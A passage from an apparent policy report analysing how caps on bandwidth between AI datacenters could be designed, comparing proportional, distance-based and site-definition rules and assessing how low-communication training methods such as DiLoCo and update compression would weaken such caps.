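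The January 2026 rule again uses absolute limits to decide which chips qualify for the more lenient review. A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Introl calculates that AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, about 1% below the limit.

The same rule also sets a ratio that is much closer to a proportional link cap. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to US customers for use in the United States, so the limit rises with a company's US sales. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that this would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. A proportional link cap would likewise limit bandwidth relative to capacity, but it would not limit total bandwidth unless the law also limited the size of the sites.

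## Whose compute counts when sites differ in size

When a 1 GW site connects to a 100 MW site, a proportional limit has to specify whose megawatts count. The law could base the limit on the smaller site, on the sum of the two capacities or on their product. It could also cap each site's total traffic with other sites, as the earlier examples did, rather than limit each link.

Every rule in the next table allows 100 Gbit/s between two 1 GW sites. The slowdowns are calculated for a 100-day run, assuming a dense model, the critical batch size and full overlap of communication with computation. Under these assumptions, a joint run with 1.1 GW of power needs a link of about 2.6 Tbit/s.

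| Rule | Limit between a 1 GW site and a 100 MW site | Slowdown of joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller site: 0.1 Gbit/s per MW at the smaller site | 10 Gbit/s | 260 times |
| Sum: 0.05 Gbit/s per MW at both sites together | 55 Gbit/s | 47 times |
| Product: 0.0001 Gbit/s × MW at one site × MW at the other | 10 Gbit/s | 260 times |
| Total traffic: 0.1 Gbit/s per MW for all of a site's links | at most 10 Gbit/s | at least 260 times |

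For a single link, capping each site's total traffic has the same effect as the smaller-site rule, since the smaller site cannot send or receive more than its own total. Network engineers use a similar rule, the hose model, which limits only the traffic entering and leaving each point. *Shortest Path versus Multi-Hub Routing in Networks with Uncertain Demand* (2013) notes that any pair can then exchange at most the smaller of their two limits. *Competitive and Deterministic Embeddings of Virtual Networks* (2011) describes the alternative, the customer-pipe model, which specifies a rate for every pair. A regulator would use these models to restrict capacity rather than to provide enough of it, as engineers do.

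The two rules differ once a third site joins. The smaller-site rule lets a 1 GW site exchange 100 Gbit/s with each of the other 1 GW sites, however many there are, while a limit on total traffic requires it to divide 100 Gbit/s among them.

The sum rule is looser because a large site raises the limit on every link it has. Even a 1 MW site could have a 50 Gbit/s link to a 1 GW site. An operator could therefore use 80 of these small sites to relay 4 Tbit/s between two 1 GW sites, enough to train together at full speed. The law could prohibit relaying, but inspectors would then have to trace where the data ended up.

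All four rules are stricter than they need to be for this pair. The 100 MW site adds only 10% to the power of the 1 GW site, so linking them is pointless if it slows training by more than about 10%. Any limit below about 2 Tbit/s would slow training by more than that, even if the developer used larger batches. Small sites matter mainly when an operator can combine many of them.

### Dividing the sites

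Operators have some choice over where one site ends and another begins. Suppose the owner of two 1 GW campuses divides each into ten legally separate sites of 100 MW. This creates 100 pairs with one site from each campus. Before the division, every rule made joint training 41 times slower than on an unrestricted link. The next table shows the calculated effect of the division, including a fixed limit of 100 Gbit/s per pair for comparison.

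| Rule | Limit for each pair | Total across the 100 pairs | Slowdown if the cap also applies within each campus | Slowdown if links within each campus are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit per pair | 100 Gbit/s | 10,000 Gbit/s | 4 times | none |
| Smaller site | 10 Gbit/s | 1,000 Gbit/s | 41 times | 4 times |
| Sum | 10 Gbit/s | 1,000 Gbit/s | 41 times | 4 times |
| Product | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s | 410 times | 41 times |
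| Total traffic | at most 10 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s | 770 times | 41 times |

The totals change by the same factors whatever the original limit is. If the two campuses had started with a limit of 100 Tbit/s, the 100 pairs would be allowed a total of 10,000 Tbit/s under the fixed limit, 1,000 under the smaller-site rule and still 100 under the product rule.

The smaller-site rule permits ten times as much traffic between the campuses after the division, but the operator may gain nothing from it. If the cap also applies within each campus, the extra allowance is used up because twenty sites have to exchange far more data than two. If links within a campus are exempt, the ten sites on each campus can first combine their gradients at full speed. They then send only one gradient to the other campus, over 100 links at once, and the run is ten times faster than before the division.

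A limit on total traffic still allows 100 Gbit/s between the campuses, but traffic that used to stay inside a campus now counts against that limit.

Under the product rule, dividing the sites also doesn't change the total bandwidth allowed between them. The rule effectively gives the same allowance to every pair of chips with one chip at each end, and dividing the sites doesn't change the number of these pairs. Two 1 GW sites have about 490 billion pairs, each allowed 0.2 bits per second.

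However, when both sites double in size, the number of pairs quadruples and so does the limit, while the link rate needed for joint training rises only about 1.7 times. The product rule therefore slows larger sites less. Two 2 GW sites would be allowed 400 Gbit/s and would train 17 times slower than on an unrestricted link. Two 5 GW sites would be allowed 2,500 Gbit/s and would train less than 6 times slower, compared with 28 times slower under the smaller-site rule. Limiting sites to 1 GW would prevent this, but the product rule would still be far too strict for small sites. Two 10 MW sites would be allowed 0.01 Gbit/s, and sending the 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's design at that rate would take more than three and a half years.

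### Ring traffic and small sites

None of these rules exactly matches what training requires, because each site sends a full gradient regardless of its size. In Epoch AI's design, small sites process a smaller share of each batch but send as much data as large ones.

NVIDIA used a three-stage exchange in its two-site training run. The GPUs in each datacenter first combined their gradients, the datacenters then exchanged the results, and each datacenter distributed the combined gradient to its own GPUs. This minimizes traffic on the long link, but no such method can reduce it below a certain amount.

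Zhao and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication*, prove that any group of processors, however small, must send and receive at least the full volume of data in each exchange. For each entry of the gradient, if only one side (the group or the processors outside it) computes the final sum, that side must receive the other's contribution and send back the result. If both sides compute the sum, each needs the other's contribution. In every case, the entry crosses the group's boundary at least once in each direction. Compression can make each entry smaller, but the minimum still depends on the model and not on the group's size.

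The method of exchanging gradients matters more when there are many sites. If each of 23 sites sent its gradient to every other site, it would send 22 gradients per step, according to a formula from Avesani and colleagues. In a ring, each site would send just under two, split between its neighbors, and every link would need the same data rate.

The smallest site in Epoch AI's ring has 307 MW and the largest has 779 MW, but both need two links of 240 Tbit/s with full overlap. That is about 1,560 Gbit/s per megawatt at the smallest site and 620 at the largest. If a regulator allowed each site a total of 1,100 Gbit/s per megawatt, just enough for an average site, the smallest site could send only about 170 Tbit/s over each link. The other sites would have to wait for it, so the 100-day run would take about 142 days, and the largest site would leave about 60% of its allowance unused.

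A developer could avoid part of this delay by having large sites do more of the work of summing gradients. Zhao and Krishnamurthy cite an older theorem that at least one participant, but not necessarily every participant, must send nearly two gradients. The smallest site could connect only to a large neighbor, send it one gradient and receive the finished sum. It would then need 240 Tbit/s of its 340 Tbit/s allowance. The neighbor would carry more traffic, so this would not work for every small site at once.

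If only two sites train together, the link rate they need depends on their combined capacity, so the sum rule is the closest in form to what training requires. But if two 100 MW sites join 18 others in a ring, the link between them needs about 4 Tbit/s instead of 0.7, although neither site has changed. Training a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3 could multiply either figure by 18. A rule that matched the rate training needs would have to account for the model and the capacity of every site in the run, and inspectors cannot learn these by examining the two ends of a link.

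### Regional and university facilities

Universities and public research centers have good reasons to train across sites of different sizes. Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, note that academic computing is split among many facilities, including 19 "AI Factories" established by the European Union. They trained one 0.6-billion-parameter model across three public supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometers apart: Frontier in the United States, LUMI in Finland and Snellius in the Netherlands.

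Frontier did 5.5 times as much of the work as Snellius, and LUMI did three times as much. But each site taking part in an exchange sent about 1.4 gigabytes of model weights, because the size of the message depended only on the model. Exchanging weights only every 100 steps reduced the traffic but did not make it proportional to each site's work. The resulting model predicted text less accurately than one trained at a single site, and Palanciyan and colleagues describe the value of their method as "operational rather than competitive".

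A proportional limit could obstruct such projects even though they pose little of the risk that a link cap addresses. At 0.1 Gbit/s per megawatt, a 1 MW university cluster of about 700 H100s would be allowed 0.1 Gbit/s, a hundredth of the ordinary business internet connection that Epoch AI uses for comparison. The cluster would need 18 hours to download Llama. Two such clusters would train together about 200 times more slowly than on an unrestricted link.

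The regulator could fix this by guaranteeing every site a minimum allowance, such as 10 Gbit/s for all of its outside traffic. Operators could not easily exploit the minimum to assemble a large run. If 200 sites of 10 MW were each limited to 10 Gbit/s in total, a joint run that synchronized at every step would be about 810 times slower, because every site would still have to send nearly two gradients per step. If the minimum applied to each pair of sites instead, the same run would be only four times slower.

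A limit on total traffic is also easier to apply when sites have different owners. *Agora* (2026) describes a way to train over the public internet on accelerators owned by universities, independent researchers and other contributors. A regulator applying a smaller-site or product rule to such a group would need to know the capacity at both ends of every connection, including ends in other countries. It would need to measure only the sites in its own jurisdiction to limit total traffic.

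The notes to *Article V*, part of a draft treaty against superintelligence from If Anyone Builds It, suggest that owners of small facilities might have to move their chips into larger, monitored datacenters and use them remotely. A university that did this would share the large site's allowance with other tenants, and someone would have to decide how to divide it.

### What counts as one site

Any of these rules can give very different results depending on what the law counts as a site. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a 1 GW cluster that will span several datacenter buildings in one region. If the law counted the region as one site, Meta could connect the buildings as it liked. If the cluster had five equal buildings and the law counted each as a site, a cap of 0.1 Gbit/s per megawatt would allow each building 20 Gbit/s in total. Training across the cluster would then be about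 190 times slower, even though the size limit allows a cluster this large.

Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a database of large AI facilities, treats nearby buildings as one datacenter if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator, whether or not a network connects them. This definition works for counting datacenters, but a law that used it would let a company split a campus into separate datacenters by transferring some buildings to another company with its own operator.

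Electricity law already addresses this kind of evasion. Florida Statutes' *Large load tariffs for public electric utilities* (2026) sets special terms for customers that draw at least 50 MW at a single location. Tenants sharing a location count together, and a customer may not split the load there into smaller connections to avoid the threshold. The law does not add up one owner's separate locations. A similar definition would suit a link cap, because the cap is meant to govern connections between separate locations. US rules for small renewable power plants combine affiliated equipment at the same site, as projectfinance.law's *PURPA overhauled* explains, and utilities can challenge some claims that nearby equipment belongs to separate sites.

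The law could also define a site by its connections, but then the link cap could be no higher than the rate at which two linked sites count as one. *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It and MIRI's draft both set the threshold for a cluster at 25 Gbit/s. Under that threshold, two 1 GW sites joined by a permitted 100 Gbit/s link would count as a single 2 GW site and break the size limit.

Finally, the law has to cover facilities that have no AI chips. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, groups of accelerators send their updates to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. An operator could put that program in a conventional datacenter and connect two AI sites through it. A cap that covered only links between AI datacenters would not apply to either connection. Applying the smaller-site or product rule would reduce the permitted rate to zero, because the conventional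 datacenter has no AI capacity, and even backups would be illegal. A limit on each AI site's total traffic could avoid both problems if it counted traffic to every outside facility and was high enough for ordinary use.

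## Whether distance and latency should count

None of the limits compared so far depends on the length of the link. A lawmaker might want to allow faster long links, on the theory that distance already slows training, or faster short links, because short links have uses that long ones don't. The case for faster long links depends on how much delay training can tolerate.

For two sites, the time to exchange a gradient is

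exchange time = bits in the gradient ÷ data rate + length of fiber ÷ speed of light in fiber

A link cap limits bandwidth but doesn't change latency, which is about 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, or 24 milliseconds across the 4,800-kilometer network in Epoch AI's design. Opposite points on Earth are about 20,000 kilometers apart over the surface, so the shortest fiber between them would add about 100 milliseconds in each direction.

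Two sites can send their gradients at the same time, so each step includes this delay only once. With Epoch AI's 4.8-second steps and no overlap between communication and computation, 100 milliseconds per step would lengthen a 100-day run by about two days. Real cables take indirect routes, but a route twice as long would add only about four days. Some current runs have much longer steps. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system in which a normal step takes about 20 seconds. Distance alone therefore cannot prevent data-parallel training between sites anywhere on Earth.

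### Tensor and pipeline parallelism

Tensor parallelism is far more sensitive to delay because the chips split individual calculations and need one another's results before they can continue. It typically requires four exchanges per layer, two as the model runs forward and two as the chips compute the gradient. In a worked example for a small model, Avesani and colleagues find that the chips must exchange data every 1.5 milliseconds during the forward stage and every 3 milliseconds during the gradient stage.

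Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so splitting each layer between two sites would require 504 exchanges for one forward and backward pass. The table compares the resulting delay with that of data parallelism, assuming no overlap in either case.

| Length of fiber | One-way delay | Data parallelism: increase in a 4.8-second step | Tensor parallelism: waiting time per pass through Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
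| 25 km | 0.125 ms | 0.003% | 0.06 seconds |
| 1,000 km | 5 ms | 0.1% | 2.5 seconds |
| 4,800 km | 24 ms | 0.5% | 12 seconds |
| 20,000 km | 100 ms | 2% | 50 seconds |

Each piece of a batch needs its own pass, so the total wait could be many times longer.

Latency is a serious obstacle mainly to tensor parallelism between sites, but a cap on the link's data rate would block that method even if there were no delay. With a batch of 16 million tokens, the 504 exchanges would carry about 2,100 terabits in each direction, compared with 6.5 terabits for the gradient. At 100 Gbit/s, a single step would take almost six hours.

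Pipeline parallelism, which divides the model's layers between the sites, falls between the two. Data crosses the link only twice for each piece of the batch, once in each direction. In Avesani and colleagues' example, one transfer occurs during a 240-millisecond forward pass and the other during a 480-millisecond backward pass.

Delay can still leave chips idle. In the usual schedule, a site alternates between running one piece forward and computing the gradient for an earlier piece. If results from the other site arrive late, the site has to wait, and later pieces are delayed too. In *GeoPipe*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced this idle time by having sites run extra pieces forward at the start, so they had work to do while waiting. Each extra piece hides a one-way delay equal to half the time a site needs to run one piece forward and compute its gradient. If those two steps take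 20 and 40 milliseconds, one extra piece is enough for a 1,000-kilometer link, and four are enough for the 100-millisecond delay between opposite points on Earth. The extra pieces take more memory, because the chips must store the intermediate results of every unfinished piece.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on 64 Huawei chips in three datacenter regions connected by 120-kilometer links. The method cut the share of time lost to gaps by up to 79% and shortened each step by about 9%. Light crosses 120 kilometers in only 0.6 milliseconds, so limited bandwidth probably caused much of the delay they were hiding.

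*GeoTrain* (2026) simulates longer delays between three unequal sites with links of about 10 Gbit/s. At a delay of 50 milliseconds, which corresponds to 10,000 kilometers of fiber, an older planning program stopped linking sites and used only one. The newer program still linked two, and training ran 13.6% faster. The distance over which a pipeline can usefully run therefore depends partly on the quality of the software.

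### Evidence from long-distance training

The best public test of long-distance data-parallel training is still the Nemotron-4 run that NVIDIA reported in 2025, which kept over 96% of its single-site speed across 1,000 kilometers. NVIDIA split 3,072 GPUs equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The GPUs ran at 49% of their peak speed, compared with 51% when they were all in one datacenter.

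NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds, twice what the distance alone implies, presumably because the fiber took a longer route and network equipment added some delay. If the training steps lasted several seconds, this delay would account for only a small part of the 4% loss. NVIDIA did not publish the link's data rate or the batch size, so the trial is good evidence that training tolerates delay but is little help in deciding where to set a cap.

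A simulation by the fiber manufacturer Corning gives a very different result. Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, modeled data-parallel training of GPT-3 on 8,192 H100s divided between two datacenters. When the datacenters were 1,000 kilometers apart, training took about 26 times as long as when they were 300 meters apart. In a smaller simulated cluster, doubling the link's data rate hardly helped. They concluded that the best distance between two clusters is 10 to 100 kilometers.

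The likely explanation is that the simulated sites communicate very often, exchanging gradients layer by layer in many small messages instead of collecting them over a large batch. GPT-3 has 96 layers. If each waited for its own 10-millisecond round trip, the delays would add about one second to every step. A 40-millisecond step would then take 25 times as long, but a six-second step would take only 16% longer. The paper does not give its batch size, but a 26-fold slowdown suggests very short steps. A developer with distant sites would use larger batches and fewer messages, as NVIDIA did.

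An earlier forecast also appears too pessimistic. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, put the round trip between the US coasts at 43 milliseconds and thought this delay would be hard to overcome in ordinary synchronized training, but it is less than 1% of a five-second step. They expected developers to synchronize less often as distances grew, which further reduces the effect of delay. Palanciyan and colleagues found that communication added only 6% to their transatlantic run when the sites exchanged weights every 1,000 steps.

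Lost data also delays a transfer more over long distances, because the sender takes longer to learn that it is missing. In *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*, Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026) simulated a 250-megabyte transfer that arrived over a link with a 5-millisecond delay while the receiving datacenter's own chips were exchanging data. The network dropped about 91% of the transfer's packets, and resending them lengthened the transfer from about 20 milliseconds to 32.5. Storing the excess packets near their destination avoided this, but shortened whole training steps by only about 5% at most. Such losses therefore slow training too little for a regulator to rely on them to keep sites from working together.

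Reinforcement learning also tolerates latency. *TensorHub* (2026) tested weight updates between two datacenters. With an ordinary method, each receiving GPU waited 7.8 seconds, mainly because many copies were competing for the same bandwidth. Sending a single copy between the datacenters cut the wait to 2.5 seconds for the first GPUs and less than half a second for the others.

### What operators build without a cap

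Large companies already build networks for joint training, and they account for distance much as the calculations above suggest. Meta's system for about 100,000 GPUs spans several nearby buildings. Salpekar and colleagues report that the delay between GPUs in different buildings is 30 times the delay within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each full copy of the model inside one building and sends only data-parallel traffic between buildings.

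Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light a bottleneck inside a datacenter, and the company uses two-story buildings to shorten the cables between racks. Yet Microsoft has also connected its Atlanta datacenter to one in Wisconsin, roughly 1,000 kilometers away, to train models across both sites. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, the company chose separate locations based on where land and power were available, and it has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the dedicated network.

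In April 2026 Google announced a network that can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in a single datacenter and more than a million across several sites (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026, *What’s next in Google AI infrastructure*). These figures describe the network's capacity, not a completed training run. Google uses separate networks within a pod, between pods at one site and between sites (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026, *Introducing Virgo Network, Google’s scale-out AI data center fabric*). NVIDIA now sells equipment for linking sites. In its tests across 10 kilometers, the equipment combined results between GPUs at up to 1.9 times the rate of ordinary Ethernet.

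Distance affects cost more than it affects training speed. According to Patel and colleagues, operators can plug optical transceivers directly into their datacenter switches for links of less than about 50 kilometers. Longer routes need amplifiers every 60 to 100 kilometers and more complex telecom equipment. On land, though, most of the cost is permits and digging, so a cable with 1,000 pairs of fibers costs only slightly more than one with 200. At the prices in Epoch AI's design, 1,000 kilometers of buried cable would cost about $60 million, or 0.5% of the roughly $12 billion needed to build a 1 GW site, excluding chips.

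Without a cap, operators would probably build their fastest links between nearby sites and somewhat slower ones over long distances. Patel and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect 5 Pbit/s between campuses in one region and 1 Pbit/s between regions. Even the slower of these is hundreds of times what two 1 GW sites need to train a dense model together. Undersea cables carry less because they often have only 8 to 12 fiber pairs, but a single pair can carry at least 20 Tbit/s, five times what those two sites need.

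Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, since linked sites have more points of failure and need permits in several places. Above 10 GW, it expects them to spread training across sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. A size limit would push companies toward linked sites much sooner.

### Caps that rise or fall with distance

Latency gives no reason to allow noticeably faster links over longer distances. Sending one gradient between two 1 GW sites over a 100 Gbit/s link takes about 720 seconds. Placing the sites on opposite sides of the Earth would add 0.1 seconds, and raising the permitted rate by 0.014% would make up for this.

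The opposite rule would allow faster links over short distances. The next table applies two invented formulas to a pair of 1 GW sites, under the same training assumptions as before. One allows 1 Gbit/s for each kilometer between the sites. The other allows 100,000 Gbit/s divided by the distance in kilometers.

| Distance between sites | Looser cap for longer links | Slowdown | Tighter cap for longer links | Slowdown |
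|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km | 25 Gbit/s | 160 times | 4,000 Gbit/s | almost none |
| 100 km | 100 Gbit/s | 41 times | 1,000 Gbit/s | 4 times |
| 1,000 km | 1,000 Gbit/s | 4 times | 100 Gbit/s | 41 times |
| 4,000 km | 4,000 Gbit/s | almost none | 25 Gbit/s | 160 times |

Looser caps for longer links would encourage operators to get around the size limit by building 1 GW sites in different states, wherever power was available, and training across them at full speed. An operator might also disguise a short link as a long one by sending the data along a detour.

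Tighter caps for longer links are easier to defend, because distant backups and finished models can usually be sent slowly. The rule would also confine fast joint training to one region, where the local power supply limits how much an operator can build. Scazzariello and colleagues cite research suggesting that, beyond a certain scale, no area with a 100-kilometer radius has enough power and cooling. But a region might still support several gigawatts, several times the limit in this example.

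To cheat on this rule, an operator would have to make a long link look short. Inspectors can test for this by timing a message, because a site that answers within one millisecond must be less than 100 kilometers away by ordinary fiber. A slow answer doesn't prove that the site is far away, since an operator can always add delay. The law would also have to measure the whole path between AI sites, or an operator could divide a 1,000-kilometer link into twenty legally separate links of 50 kilometers each.

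### An exemption for nearby sites

A simpler version would exempt all links within a set radius, such as 50 kilometers. One legitimate reason for this exemption is synchronous backup, in which a database treats a change as complete only after a second site has stored it. Every change has to wait for a round trip between the sites, which takes at least 1 millisecond at 100 kilometers and 10 milliseconds at 1,000, so companies keep these copies fairly close together.

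Synchronous backup needs a short delay, but not necessarily a high data rate. A database that records one gigabyte of changes per second needs about 8 Gbit/s, which fits within a 100 Gbit/s cap. The better argument for exempting neighboring sites is that operators often build them to work as one system and may send many kinds of traffic between them.

Google's sites in Iowa and Nebraska show how a radius would work in practice. Three of them, in Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion, are about 15 miles (24 kilometers) from one another, and a fourth, in Lincoln, is about 50 miles (80 kilometers) away, according to Patel and colleagues. In 2024, Patel and colleagues expected the four to form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026. The following table gives each site's capacity from Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, *Google Omaha*, *Google Papillion* and *Google Lincoln*. Power figures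 cover the computing equipment but not cooling.

| Site | Power in 2026 | H100-equivalents in 2026 | Projected power by late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council Bluffs (East) | 237 MW | 339,000 | 237 MW |
| Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | 395 MW |
| Papillion | 237 MW | 101,000 | 237 MW |
| Lincoln | 141 MW | 198,000 | 283 MW |
| Total | 852 MW | 837,000 | 1,152 MW |

The projected total is probably low, because it leaves out two buildings under construction in Papillion. The table also omits Google's older campus in western Council Bluffs, which had close to 300 MW in 2024, much of it for ordinary computing.

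A 50-kilometer exemption would let Google connect the first three sites without restriction, but the cap would apply to their links to Lincoln. A 100-kilometer exemption would cover all four sites. With an 80-kilometer exemption, the result for Lincoln could depend on whether inspectors measured from the fence or the nearest building, and along the road or in a straight line. Yet the delay to Lincoln is only about a quarter of a millisecond longer than the delay between the other sites, which makes no practical difference to data-parallel training.

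Whatever radius a rule exempted, companies would build just inside it. Under a 50-kilometer exemption, an operator could put five 1 GW sites in one area and train across all 5 GW. If each site only had to be within 50 kilometers of the next, a line of 21 1-GW sites could stretch 1,000 kilometers and train as a single 21 GW system, because data can pass from neighbor to neighbor as it does in a ring.

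A radius based only on distance would also exempt links between different companies. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that in New Albany, Ohio, Google and Meta have sites across the street from each other. The law would let these competitors combine their sites while restricting Google's link to its own site in Lincoln.

To close these gaps, the law could count all sites joined by exempt links as one site for the size limit. The 5 GW group and the 21-site chain would then be illegal. If the law counted only the sites in the table and only the power of their computing equipment, Google could link all four of its sites without restriction today. By late 2028 the group would exceed 1 GW, and Google would have to stop expanding or accept a cap on some of its links. The radius would still be a sharp cutoff, but crossing it would no longer let an operator escape the size limit.

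### A required minimum delay

A law could instead require a minimum delay between sites. Adding 100 milliseconds would make tensor parallelism impractical, but a cap on the data rate already does that. The same delay would slow data-parallel training very little. In the example with two 1 GW sites, each step takes about 18 seconds to compute, so the delay would also have to be about 18 seconds to double the length of the run, assuming communication and computation do not overlap. Light takes that long to travel through 3.6 million kilometers of fiber.

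Even an 18-second delay might not be enough to slow training, because a developer who accepts late updates can have the sites process the next batch while they wait. Longer delays would force the sites to use older updates, and at some point the model would learn less from each step.

Ordinary uses would suffer much sooner. Synchronous backup would become useless, and a user whose request had to cross the link would wait 18 seconds for any response. Other backups and transfers of finished models could tolerate the delay, but a regulator can already restrict those more effectively by allowing them only over a fast connection that opens briefly at scheduled times.

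Faster fiber could also weaken a rule that relied on distance to create delay. Light travels about 50% faster through hollow-core fiber, which guides it through air instead of glass. In Papavasileiou and colleagues' simulation, hollow-core fiber reduced the slowdown at 1,000 kilometers from 26 times to 17 times. A minimum delay set in milliseconds would still apply if operators switched to this fiber, but they would have to add the missing delay with equipment that inspectors would need to check.

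## Training methods that communicate less

The link rates calculated so far assume that sites exchange a full gradient at every training step. A developer can send much less by letting each site train alone for many steps between exchanges and by compressing each update. In tests on models of up to a few billion parameters, these changes cut traffic several hundredfold with little loss of quality. One training run of a 72-billion-parameter model cut traffic about 2,000-fold, although nobody has measured how much this lowered the model's quality.

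### How DiLoCo works

Most of these methods build on DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) developed it at Google DeepMind from federated averaging, an older technique for training one model on data held in many places.

Every site starts with the same copy of the model. Each then trains its copy on its own data for a set number of steps, called local steps (H), and sends nothing to the others. At the end of the round, each site subtracts its current parameters from the ones it started with. The sites exchange these differences and average them:

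outer gradient = average over all sites of (starting parameters − parameters after H local steps)

A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, uses this average to update the starting copy. All the sites then begin the next round from the updated copy.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and after 500 local steps it is 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. It fell by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08, so simple averaging would set it to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also has momentum, so it partly continues in the direction of earlier rounds. If those rounds also lowered the parameter, the new value might be 0.90.

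The list of differences has one entry per parameter, so each exchange is as large as an ordinary gradient exchange. The method reduces communication by making fewer exchanges. With 500 local steps between exchanges, a 64,000-step run needs only 128 exchanges.

Douillard and colleagues tested such a run with eight groups of machines and a 150-million-parameter model, which they had first trained for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while data-parallel training with the same data and computation reached 15.30. Training on that data in smaller batches, with eight times as many updates, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

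Increasing the number of local steps from 50 to 1,000 cut communication 20-fold and raised perplexity by only 2.9%. However, the largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo lowers the average data rate, but it still sends a whole model's worth of data at once, and the sites wait for it to arrive. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divided the model into fragments of three layers each and synchronized the fragments at different times. Each fragment still crossed the link only once every 100 steps, and the sites kept training while it was on its way. They also sent each entry as a 4-bit number instead of the usual 16-bit one.

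The Streaming DiLoCo paper compares the method with ordinary data parallelism by training a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens with each. Both versions ended with a loss of 2.45. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. Ordinary training exchanged 4,418 terabytes between the two groups of machines, and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11. This 400-fold reduction is what 100 local steps and fourfold compression should give. At four billion parameters, the largest size tested, the loss was 2.26 with Streaming DiLoCo and 2.25 with ordinary training.

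Spreading the transfer out over time helps a great deal under a link cap, because a cap limits the rate at any moment. In a simulation of a 100-billion-parameter model, keeping the chips computing 95% of the time required a link of 391 Gbit/s with ordinary training, 49 Gbit/s with basic DiLoCo and 1.1 Gbit/s with Streaming DiLoCo. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, the simulated requirement fell from about 1 Tbit/s to 4 Gbit/s.

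These methods also tolerate slow delivery because they send data during training. In tests on a smaller model, updates that arrived as many as ten steps late raised the loss by less than 0.2%.

### Quality at larger scales

Evidence so far suggests that the loss of quality shrinks as models grow, which gives less reason to expect a link cap to deter the largest runs. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using 30 local steps. With eight copies of the model training separately, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9% higher than ordinary training's at the smallest size and 1.1% higher at the largest. With two copies, it was 0.7% higher at the smallest size and 0.1% lower at the largest. The researchers used these results to choose settings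 for models of 4 billion and 10 billion parameters, and DiLoCo beat ordinary training at both sizes, as predicted.

Because loss falls slowly as computation increases, a 1.1% difference in loss corresponds to a much larger difference in computation. Judging by how much ordinary training improved between 1.3 billion and 2.4 billion parameters, it is equivalent to wasting about a fifth of the run's computation. This estimate is rough because it uses only two points. A developer who gains access to eight sites would probably accept that much waste.

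The penalty also grows with the number of copies. At 2.4 billion parameters, training with four copies gave a loss 0.3% higher than ordinary training, between the results for two copies and eight. A strict limit on the size of each site therefore adds to the effect of a limit on links, because it forces a developer to divide a large run among more copies.

Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches than ordinary training does. Larger batches mean fewer steps, which reduces the traffic further.

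*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes a method that doesn't require sites to keep pace with one another. Each group of machines trains at its own speed and sends fragments of its model to a central program, which waits briefly and then combines whatever has arrived. In tests with eight groups and dense models of up to 9 billion parameters, the method performed about as well as ordinary training. The 9-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0 on text tests, compared with 67.8 for ordinary training, and 55.3 on image tests, compared with 56.2.

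The paper includes a simulation of training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight datacenters, with one-second steps. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, ordinary training needed 198 Gbit/s. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 Gbit/s with 16-bit updates and 0.84 Gbit/s with 4-bit updates. The Decoupled DiLoCo figures may be optimistic, because the method sends one twenty-fourth of the model at each step, which takes about 5.8 Gbit/s at 16 bits by the traffic formula.

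The researchers also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of machines spread across the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as in a single datacenter, while ordinary data-parallel training over the same connections was more than ten times slower. The researchers had not reserved extra bandwidth for the test, whereas a company planning ordinary training across these sites would have.

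Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to make training more reliable. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for Decoupled DiLoCo. Companies therefore have a reason to improve these methods even where no law limits the links between their datacenters.

### Compressing the updates

The simplest form of compression is to use fewer bits for each number, but it soon reaches a limit. In the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09%, but going to 2 bits raised it by 32%, which ruined the model.

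Another approach is to send only the largest entries of each update. This worked poorly in the Streaming DiLoCo tests, but Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) made it work in *Covenant-72B* by using error feedback. Each participant keeps a record of what it leaves out and adds most of it to the next update, so a small change that persists from round to round eventually becomes large enough to send.

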